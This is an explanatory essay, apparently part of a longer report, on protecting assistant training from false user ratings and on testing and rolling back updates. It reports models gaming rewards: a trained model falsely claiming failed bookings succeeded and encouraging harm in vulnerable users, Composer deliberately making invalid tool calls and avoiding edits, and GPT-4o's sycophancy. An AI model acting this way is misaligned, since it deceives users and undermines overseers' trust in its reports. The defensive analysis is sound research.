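This is a particular problem for assistants because honest users rate so few answers. If an account's ratings counted only after it had submitted ten, a typical Google developer would need about 180 weeks to qualify, while an attacker could do it in an afternoon. The company could instead require months of ordinary use, but attackers can open accounts early and have a program use them until they qualify. They can also recruit people with established accounts, as the Amazon sellers did.

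Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. One is an entry fee, which lets the system trust newcomers immediately but excludes people who would gain too little to justify paying. The other is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An issuer gives each person a single pseudonym for a particular service, using encryption to keep it separate from their real name. People keep their privacy but can't shed a bad reputation. However, the issuer, rather than the service, then has to make sure that nobody gets two pseudonyms.

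### The influence limiter, step by step

An account's age doesn't show whether its ratings are any good. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami describe a method that gives an account more influence only when its ratings improve predictions for someone else. They first published this algorithm, the influence limiter, in 2007.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers, in which a new account starts with an allowance of 0.1 stars:

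1. The system predicts that Ana will give a film 3 stars. The new account's rating would raise the prediction to 5, but its allowance lets the prediction rise only to 3.1.
2. Ana watches the film and rates it.
3. If she gives it 4 stars, the error has fallen from 1 to 0.9. The account gains 0.1, so its allowance for the next film is 0.2.
4. If she gives it 2 stars, the error has risen from 1 to 1.1. The account loses 0.1 and has no allowance left.

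An account that keeps improving the predictions doubles its allowance each time, from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6. After four useful ratings it can move a prediction by a full star. Copying a film's average rating does little to raise the allowance, because the account gets credit only for changing the prediction in the right direction. This makes the filler ratings in an average attack much less useful to the attacker.

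An account can never do more harm than the help it has already given plus its starting allowance. To limit the total damage from up to n fake accounts to c, an operator sets each account's allowance to c ÷ n. Damage here means the extra prediction error, added up over all films. For example, to limit the damage from ten fake accounts to one star, the operator sets the allowance to 0.1. Under what Resnick and Sami call mild technical assumptions, the limit holds no matter how many honest raters there are.

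However, the bound limits only net damage, so an attacker could earn credit by rating other films accurately, then use it to push the one film they are paid to promote. The limiter also counts only the immediate effect of each rating, although a rating can distort later predictions. Resnick and Sami left that problem for future work.

### What honest raters lose

The limiter also restricts honest newcomers until they have proved themselves. Resnick and Sami show that the information it discards from each newcomer grows at most in proportion to log(n ÷ c). In the simplified version, protecting against 1,000 fake accounts instead of ten means cutting the starting allowance from 0.1 to 0.001, so an honest rater needs ten useful ratings instead of four to gain a full star of influence.

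Resnick and Sami (2008), in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, proved that any system with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard an amount of honest information that also grows with log(n ÷ c). The system needs many ratings to distinguish a knowledgeable person from somebody guessing at random, and it has to limit the influence of both until it can. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a system that guarantees a fixed limit on the damage has to ignore everyone. The guarantee is useful only if something else, such as the price of accounts, keeps n down.

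### Finding a second opinion on an assistant's answer

The influence limiter works because another user later rates the same film. Most of an assistant's answers appear once, to one person, so there is no later rating to check the first one against. The effect of a single rating is also hard to measure when a company trains on thousands of them together.

A company could create its own check on users' ratings by having experts audit a random sample of rated answers, then giving more weight to accounts whose ratings agreed with the experts. The difficulty is again the small number of ratings per account. If experts audit 1 per cent of ratings, an account with five ratings has about a 5 per cent chance of having any audited. It would need 400 ratings, on average, to have four audited.

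Another option is to group similar answers, such as all explanations of how to set up a secure connection with a particular library. An account would gain weight if its ratings predicted later ratings in the same group. This would use far more of the feedback, but for obscure subjects there may be few later ratings, and the attacker may have submitted them. In Resnick and Sami's system, Ana's own rating determines whether others helped her, so fake accounts can't gain weight by agreeing with one another. But an assistant's users share one model, and the accounts used to check a rating may belong to the person who submitted it.

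Both ideas are proposals. The influence limiter's bound on damage doesn't apply to either, so a company would have to test how much protection they gave.

### Training that tolerates false labels

Recommender operators can also limit manipulation through their choice of algorithm. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) found that common nearest-neighbour systems can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while two classes of algorithm, called linear and asymptotically linear in the paper, are relatively robust. For language models, researchers have tried to make preference tuning less sensitive to false labels.

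One simple approach is to assume that a certain share of labels is wrong. If the model gives the preferred answer a probability p, and a share ε of labels is reversed at random, the chance of seeing that label is:

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Training then fits this probability instead of p, so a label that strongly contradicts the model counts as a probable mistake. The table shows how strongly one label moves the model towards the answer chosen in that label.

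| Probability the model gave that answer | Usual pull | Pull if the developer assumes 10% false labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.07 |

This protects answers the model is already confident in. It does much less when the model is uncertain, which is when false ratings have the most effect. It also reduces the effect of a specialist's rating by more than 90 per cent when that rating corrects a confident mistake.

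More elaborate methods account for deliberate corruption rather than random errors. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Mandal and colleagues that assumes an attacker has manipulated a fraction of the examples, including the answers. Methods by Bukharin, Cheng and their colleagues consider only reversed preferences, which is closer to what an attacker who can only submit ratings can do.

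It may be reasonable to assume a small fraction of false ratings across the whole dataset, but that assumption can be badly wrong for an obscure subject, where false ratings can easily outnumber honest ones. The model could perform well on average while giving wrong answers about that subject.

### Removing the reason to lie

A training method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever everyone else reports. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the following example to show that existing methods are not strategyproof.

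Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about brevity. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on brevity. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike brevity as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The lie raises the first rater's satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0.

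Complete protection can make a model much less satisfying to people. With k raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, produce a model that gives people only 1/k of the satisfaction they could have had, or 1 per cent for 100 raters. The proof relies on a classic result about voting, that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one voter or always choose between the same two options.

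Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, such as its level of detail, and takes the median across raters. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimates within the margin of error. If five raters value a feature at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, both the mean and the median are 0.3. If the last rater exaggerates and reports 3, the mean rises to 0.8 but the median stays at 0.3.

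The most that one rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each person makes. Four times as many comparisons halve it. Leaving out constants and some technical factors, the loss in quality is at most about:

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

With 10 features and 1,000 raters, the first term is 0.1. Each rater would have to make a billion comparisons to bring the second term down to 0.1. These terms set only an upper limit on the loss, so the real loss could be far smaller, but the limit gives no useful assurance to a company whose users each rate an answer or two.

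The assumptions are also hard to meet. People's preferences must be simple weighted sums of known features, and the model must be able to produce any combination of those features. An assistant can't meet the second assumption, because it can't give the most detailed answer and the shortest one at the same time.

The guarantee covers only one dishonest rater, which is its main weakness against fake accounts. Someone who controls three of the five accounts in the example controls the median. The method would suit a panel of known annotators better than a product that anyone can join.

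### Requiring agreement across groups

In X's Community Notes, users write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. The system deals with organized raters by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that X's algorithm uses matrix factorization to place each rater on a scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political orientation. Meta, TikTok and Google have similar systems.

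Suppose 90 raters at one end of the scale call a note helpful, which counts as 1, and ten at the other end call it unhelpful, which counts as 0. The average is 0.9. The algorithm instead fits a straight line through the ratings and takes its height at the middle of the scale, which is 0.5. It then subtracts the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, about 0.17. The result of 0.33 is below the threshold of 0.40, so X doesn't show the note. If the ten opponents also found it helpful, the result would be 0.83. (The real algorithm also adjusts for how generous each rater is and moderates extreme estimates.)

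More supporters at one end would not help this note, but a few accounts that appear to hold different views can. In simulations using X's historical data, Selvam and colleagues found that up to 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median scores could pass the threshold with fewer than ten additional ratings. None of the notes the algorithm had scored as clearly unhelpful could. They estimated the cost at about $30 per note, mostly for phone plans, because X requires a number from a trusted carrier.

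That estimate covers only the core algorithm. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, checks scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, and requires at least four favourable ratings from each side.

As part of the study, X added a safeguard to Community Notes that is similar to an audited sample. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings that X asked contributors to give, and withholds the note if this score differs too much from the original. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate. If X asked a random 1 per cent of raters, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. This estimate comes from a model, not from observed attacks. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes.

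### When the rule suppresses good notes

Strict approval rules make it easier for users to block content. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. When about 20 per cent of raters coordinated against helpful notes with one political slant, the algorithm published none of those notes and treated the others normally. If honest raters were polarized or preferred to rate notes from one side, as few as 5 per cent of raters acting together could suppress 90 per cent of the targeted notes.

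X's data contained about 1.15 million raters, so 5 to 20 per cent would be roughly 58,000 to 230,000 accounts. That is far more than the handful needed to promote one note, but these attackers were suppressing a whole category.

The algorithm includes a filter that ignores people whose ratings often disagree with the final decisions. In another simulation, attackers opposed helpful notes of every kind, and the filter worked until they made up about 12 per cent of raters. Beyond that point, the attackers changed the final decisions, so their ratings no longer looked wrong. A company that judged its users by how well they agreed with one another could have the same problem.

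The rule also withholds many good notes when there is no attack. In most of the simulations with honest raters, around 40 per cent or more of the helpful notes went unpublished. Truong and colleagues report that only 8.3 per cent of notes on X reached "helpful" status up to January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Some of the rest were presumably poor, so this figure doesn't show how often the rule withholds good notes.

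Applying a rule like this to an assistant would require several ratings of the same answer, or of closely related ones, and enough history to know which users normally disagree. That may be feasible for popular political questions, where one side might organize to change the answers. It makes less sense for questions about a software library, because people on opposite political sides may share the same misunderstanding of security certificates, and the rule would reject a correction that only specialists recognize.

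X's random-sample check might transfer better. The company would ask randomly chosen users to rate answers to other people's questions, so that attackers couldn't rate answers to their own prompts. But this would show people's conversations to strangers, unless the company used invented questions or got permission. The raters would also lack an ordinary user's main advantage, which is knowing what they wanted from the answer.

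### Comparing the limits

| Safeguard | What it limits | Cost to honest minorities | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per account or subject | Many false ratings from a few accounts | Loses feedback from the most active raters | Chatbot Arena has rate limits, but the attack simulations left them out |
| Less weight for new accounts | Replacing banned accounts cheaply | Ignores newcomers and people who rarely rate | Proof in a simplified game |
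| Influence limiter | Total error caused by a set number of accounts | Restricts every new rater; few later ratings on rare subjects | Proofs for recommenders |
| Tolerating false labels | A small share of wrong labels | Weakens correct ratings that contradict the model | Research methods; protection depends on the assumed share |
| Median of raters' preferences | One rater's gain from lying | Can ignore what fewer than half of raters want | Proofs under strong assumptions |
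| Agreement across groups | Pressure from one side | Withholds answers that only specialists or one group recognize as good | Operates on X for notes, not for training assistants |
| Random-sample check | Accounts that choose what to rate | Small groups may have too few people in the sample | Operates on X; hundredfold cost increase is an estimate |

A cap per subject is probably the easiest of these to add to an assistant, because it needs neither a long rating history nor a second rating of the same answer. It should be combined with a delay or cost for new accounts, since it does little if an attacker can open many accounts almost for free. A company that can afford expert audits should focus them on subjects where honest ratings are few and bad answers could do serious harm, such as the security settings of little-used software. The other safeguards have the least feedback to work with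 on those subjects.

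## Testing an updated model before and after release

False ratings that get past every filter and cap look like ordinary feedback, so a company has to test what the updated model does rather than assume that clean-looking data has made it safe. Testing would be necessary even if every user rated honestly, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it had to withdraw an update to ChatGPT.

### The update that flattered everyone

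OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company usually tested many small changes separately and then combined them into one updated model. The April update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, included changes to how ChatGPT used feedback, memory and recent data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in reinforcement learning.

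The new model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that each looked beneficial had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

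OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it. The offline tests, which score a model's answers without involving users, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

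Some expert testers who tried the model told OpenAI that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried it and found it too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI relied on the quantitative results instead and released the update.

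The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Nobody had attacked ChatGPT. Its users had simply rated answers according to what they liked.

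### When the test repeats the mistake

OpenAI's A/B test measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 1 per cent of frank answers and 1.2 per cent of flattering ones. Training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and the A/B test then shows up to 20 per cent more thumbs-ups. The test measures the increase correctly but can't show that it comes from flattery.

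An A/B test collects new ratings, mostly from honest people, so it doesn't automatically repeat the attackers' false ones, but an attack on a narrow subject would hardly show up in the results. If one conversation in 100,000 concerns a particular software library, a test with a million conversations would include about ten on that library. If users rated 1 per cent of conversations, the company would most likely receive no ratings of those ten.

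A reward model trained on the same ratings would share their errors, so at least some tests need a standard that doesn't come from user ratings, such as expert judgment or a program that checks whether code is secure.

### Learning to manipulate 2 per cent of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how far training on user approval can go wrong. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate its users. In each round, these users talked with the model and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to especially good or bad conversations. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings with KTO and repeated the process until user satisfaction stopped rising.

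In one set of conversations about booking travel, the booking tool always failed, but the simulated users couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when the model mentioned it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another set, users described a harmful habit and approved of answers that encouraged it, and the model learned to give such answers.

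Those users all gave feedback that rewarded harm, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. The researchers therefore repeated the second experiment with a population in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and acted appropriately with the vast majority of the others. It could still target the vulnerable users when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

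A company could easily miss this. If the model gave harmful answers to half of the vulnerable users and nobody else, only 1 per cent of users would receive them. Average satisfaction would rise, because those users would approve of the answers.

All the study's users were simulated, and they came with short descriptions that may have made them easier to tell apart than real people. The models were also small by present standards. The researchers found harmful behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one model, but the results don't show how often it would happen in a commercial product.

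### Which safeguards work against both problems

Williams and colleagues list malicious ratings as one of four reasons feedback might reward harm. The other three apply to honest users, who like agreement, judge answers before the consequences appear, and can't see everything the assistant did. A rating has the same effect on training whatever the reason for it, but some safeguards only work against attackers.

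| Safeguard | False ratings from an attacker | Honest ratings that mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for fake or coordinated accounts | Can remove them | Doesn't help, because the accounts are genuine |
| Caps and delays for new accounts | Raise the cost of an attack | Help little, because the error is spread over many users |
| Checking the content of approved answers | Can remove obvious cases | Can remove obvious cases |
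| Rewards from experts as well as users | Help if the experts cover the subject | Help if the experts recognize the harm |
| Testing the updated model | Helps if the tests cover the subject | Helps if the tests cover the harm and the people affected |
| Restoring an earlier version | Helps if it predates the attack | Helps if it predates the problem |

Williams and colleagues tested content checks by having OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions of the filter they tried was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model being trained from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to recognize as harmful.

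The filter removed much of the harmful material from the conversations about personal problems, but the model still learned from the remaining borderline conversations to encourage harmful habits. A company could therefore read every example in its training set, find none that is clearly unacceptable, and still train a harmful model.

### How Cursor checks its models

Because Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, it has little time for testing. Jackson and colleagues describe a set of automatic tests that each version must pass before release. The main one, CursorBench, uses real tasks from Cursor's own engineers. This partly protects it from attack, since outsiders who send false feedback can't change the tasks.

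Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further tests for particular habits. One checks whether the model edits code when the user has only asked a question, and others cover ambiguous requests and interruptions. For each habit, Cursor's developers choose situations likely to bring it out and write a scoring guide. They also watch for unexpected behaviour during training, and once found that the model had started writing long passages of reasoning in code comments.

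After release, Cursor studies how developers respond. Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, writes that these studies catch problems the offline tests miss, such as answers that an automatic grader marks correct but that are worse to work with. Cursor looks for several measures moving in the same direction, so one misleading measure is less likely to decide a release. However, OpenAI's update did well on several measures that all reflected what users liked.

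Even with these checks, Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer learned to avoid bad rewards instead of doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding every example with an invalid call, so Composer received no penalty for those examples. It learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task.

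Suppose success earns 1 point and failure loses 1. A task with a 20 per cent chance of success averages 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6 points, so an invalid call, which scores zero, is the better choice. Cursor solved this by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the problem.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are often useful, but the reward gave the model no incentive to return to editing. Cursor's monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits, and Cursor changed the reward.

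The invalid tool calls show why discarding suspicious examples can be risky. If the model can affect which examples the company discards, it may learn to produce more of them. Counting the discarded examples as failures worked for Cursor. Williams and colleagues tried the same with the conversations their filter rejected, but it wasn't clearly better than leaving them out.

### Comparing old and new answers

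A company could combine these checks into five steps: compare the old and new models, examine subjects with unusual feedback, retrain without suspect data, release the new model in stages, and keep the records needed to restore the old one. This is a proposal based on the evidence above, not an established procedure.

The comparison can't rely on general benchmarks alone. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, learning false facts barely changed the model's score on a general knowledge test. The score fell from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent when the attacker could write the training examples, and stayed at around 60 per cent when the attacker could only submit ratings.

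A general benchmark covers so many subjects that a change in one of them hardly affects the score. If one question in 1,000 concerned the attacker's subject and the model started getting it wrong, the score would fall by 0.1 percentage points. Even a benchmark for the right kind of harm can miss the change. The models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored about the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as they had before training, and when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's. The tests didn't include the personal details that triggered the harmful answers.

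The fixed questions should therefore cover particular subjects where a wrong answer would do serious harm. Each model has to answer every question many times, because its answers vary. If the share of programs that skip a security check rises from 5 to 60 per cent, 20 answers from each model will usually be enough to detect the change, since about one of the old model's programs and 12 of the new model's would skip the check. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, the company would need about 430 answers from each.

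Testing many questions also produces false alarms. If chance alone triggers an alarm on 1 per cent of 10,000 questions, the company gets about 100 false alarms. Retesting only those questions with newly generated answers would leave about one.

The company should also compare the new model with much older versions. A product that updates every five hours can release 33 versions in a week. If each one raised the share of insecure code by 0.3 percentage points, a test against the previous version would probably miss the increase, but the share would rise by about 10 points over the week.

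### Following the feedback

No fixed set of test questions can cover every subject an attacker might choose, so the company can use the feedback to decide what else to test. If answers about a software library normally receive ten ratings a month and then receive 110 in one month, that is a good reason to have somebody who knows the library write new questions about it. The same applies if most of the ratings on a subject come from a few accounts or from accounts opened in the same week.

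A new version of the library could cause the same pattern. But asking extra questions takes little effort and doesn't penalize anyone, so the company can investigate on much weaker evidence than it would need to discard feedback or ban an account.

The new questions should include ordinary requests, which show what users would see, and forced choices, which can reveal smaller changes. The company should also ask the same question on behalf of different kinds of user. A model that gives good advice to a confident person may give bad advice to one who seems dependent on it.

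An attacker who spreads ratings over months and many accounts might not create a noticeable concentration of ratings. The company then depends on its fixed questions or on complaints after release to detect the attack.

### Retraining without a suspect group

An update usually includes new data and new training methods as well as ratings, so a changed answer doesn't show which of them caused the change. To test whether a suspect group of accounts contributed, the company can train a copy of the model in the same way but without their ratings. If the copy no longer gives the bad answer, those ratings probably contributed to it. Hillel and colleagues made the same kind of comparison by training models with and without poisoned examples.

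Two training runs can differ by chance, so the company also needs a copy trained with the same number of randomly chosen ratings removed. If the bad answer disappears from that copy too, the suspect group may not be responsible.

If there are many suspect groups, the company can retrain the model without half of them, see whether the bad answer goes away, and repeat the process on the half responsible. This would find one responsible group among 64 in six training runs, not counting the runs needed to check for chance. It fails if two groups each submitted enough false ratings to produce the bad answer, because the answer would remain if only one of them were removed.

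Retraining a large model to check every suspicion would be expensive. A company could first retrain a smaller model, but the result might not hold for the larger one. Removing a suspect group's feedback and retraining also wouldn't have helped much with the GPT-4o update, since there was no suspect group. OpenAI would have had to compare a version trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to one trained without them.

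### Releasing in stages

Even a model that passes these tests should go to a small share of users first, because that limits the harm from any problem the tests missed. OpenAI completed its rollout in two days and recognized the problem two days later. If it had stopped at 5 per cent of users for a week, and had still noticed the complaints from that much smaller group, most users would never have seen the flattering version.

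OpenAI has since said it will consider adding a testing stage in which volunteers give direct feedback. It also promised to treat problems such as unreliability and inappropriate personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. That rule would have applied to its expert testers' doubts.

A staged release, like an A/B test, is less useful against a narrow attack, because few conversations in the first stage would concern the attacker's subject. The company would learn more by asking the new model hundreds of test questions on that subject.

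### Keeping a way back

To undo an update, a company needs more than the previous model. It should keep:

- each released model, and any reward model used to train it
- the feedback that went into each update, with the weight of each example
- a code for each account, so that the company can find all its ratings without storing a name
- the settings and filters used in training.

Keeping users' conversations for a long time conflicts with protecting their privacy, so the company has to decide how far back its records need to go. If it removes every trace of which account sent each rating, it can still restore an old model, but it can't pick out one attacker's ratings and retrain without them.

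The earlier version may also have problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version of GPT-4o from late March that was also sycophantic, because going back further would have lost that version's improvements in maths, science and coding. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5, introduced in August 2025, gives sycophantic answers less than a third as often.

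An old model can also stay in use after its developer removes it from the main product. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, other companies' assistants could still use it through the API, as Telecinco's *OpenAI apaga ChatGPT 4-o, su modelo más polémico por ser 'complaciente'* (2026) explains. A company that discovers an attack therefore has to find every product that uses the affected model.

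### Deleting a rating and undoing its effect

Recovery is easier for a recommender. If a site shows plain averages, deleting the false ratings immediately restores each film's honest average. In a system that compares users, deleted profiles can no longer be anyone's neighbours. With matrix factorization, the operator has to fit the user and item vectors again, but can do so using only the remaining ratings.

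The recovery isn't always complete, because the operator may miss some fake profiles, and any honest ratings that the distorted predictions influenced stay in the database.

Deleting a false rating from an assistant's records doesn't undo its effect on the model, because training has already changed the model's parameters. If the company starts each update from the same base model and trains on all its accumulated feedback, it can remove the false ratings and retrain, much as a recommender's operator would. If each update builds on the last, the company has to return to a version from before the attack and repeat every later update without the false ratings.

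Repeating that work is especially difficult for a product like Composer, which learns from users' responses to its current version. If the company discovers an attack after a month, it may have released 144 versions, and the later feedback is about answers from models the attack had already changed. Jackson and colleagues say that training on responses to a different version is harder and more likely to reinforce a behaviour too much. The company might have to collect much of the month's feedback again.

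The company could instead keep the current model and train it to give the right answer. This is cheaper, and it might be enough for a single bad behavior, such as skipping a security check. But the company can confirm the fix only for the questions it tests, and the false ratings may have affected the answers to others. Adding an instruction to the system prompt is faster still, but it leaves the parameters unchanged, so the bad answer could return if the model runs without that instruction.

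Neither method fixes what users have already done with the bad answers. Amazon deleted many fake reviews only after the sellers had made their sales, and a program written with an insecure setting stays insecure after the assistant improves. If the company has kept the conversations, it can search them for the insecure setting and warn the people who received it.
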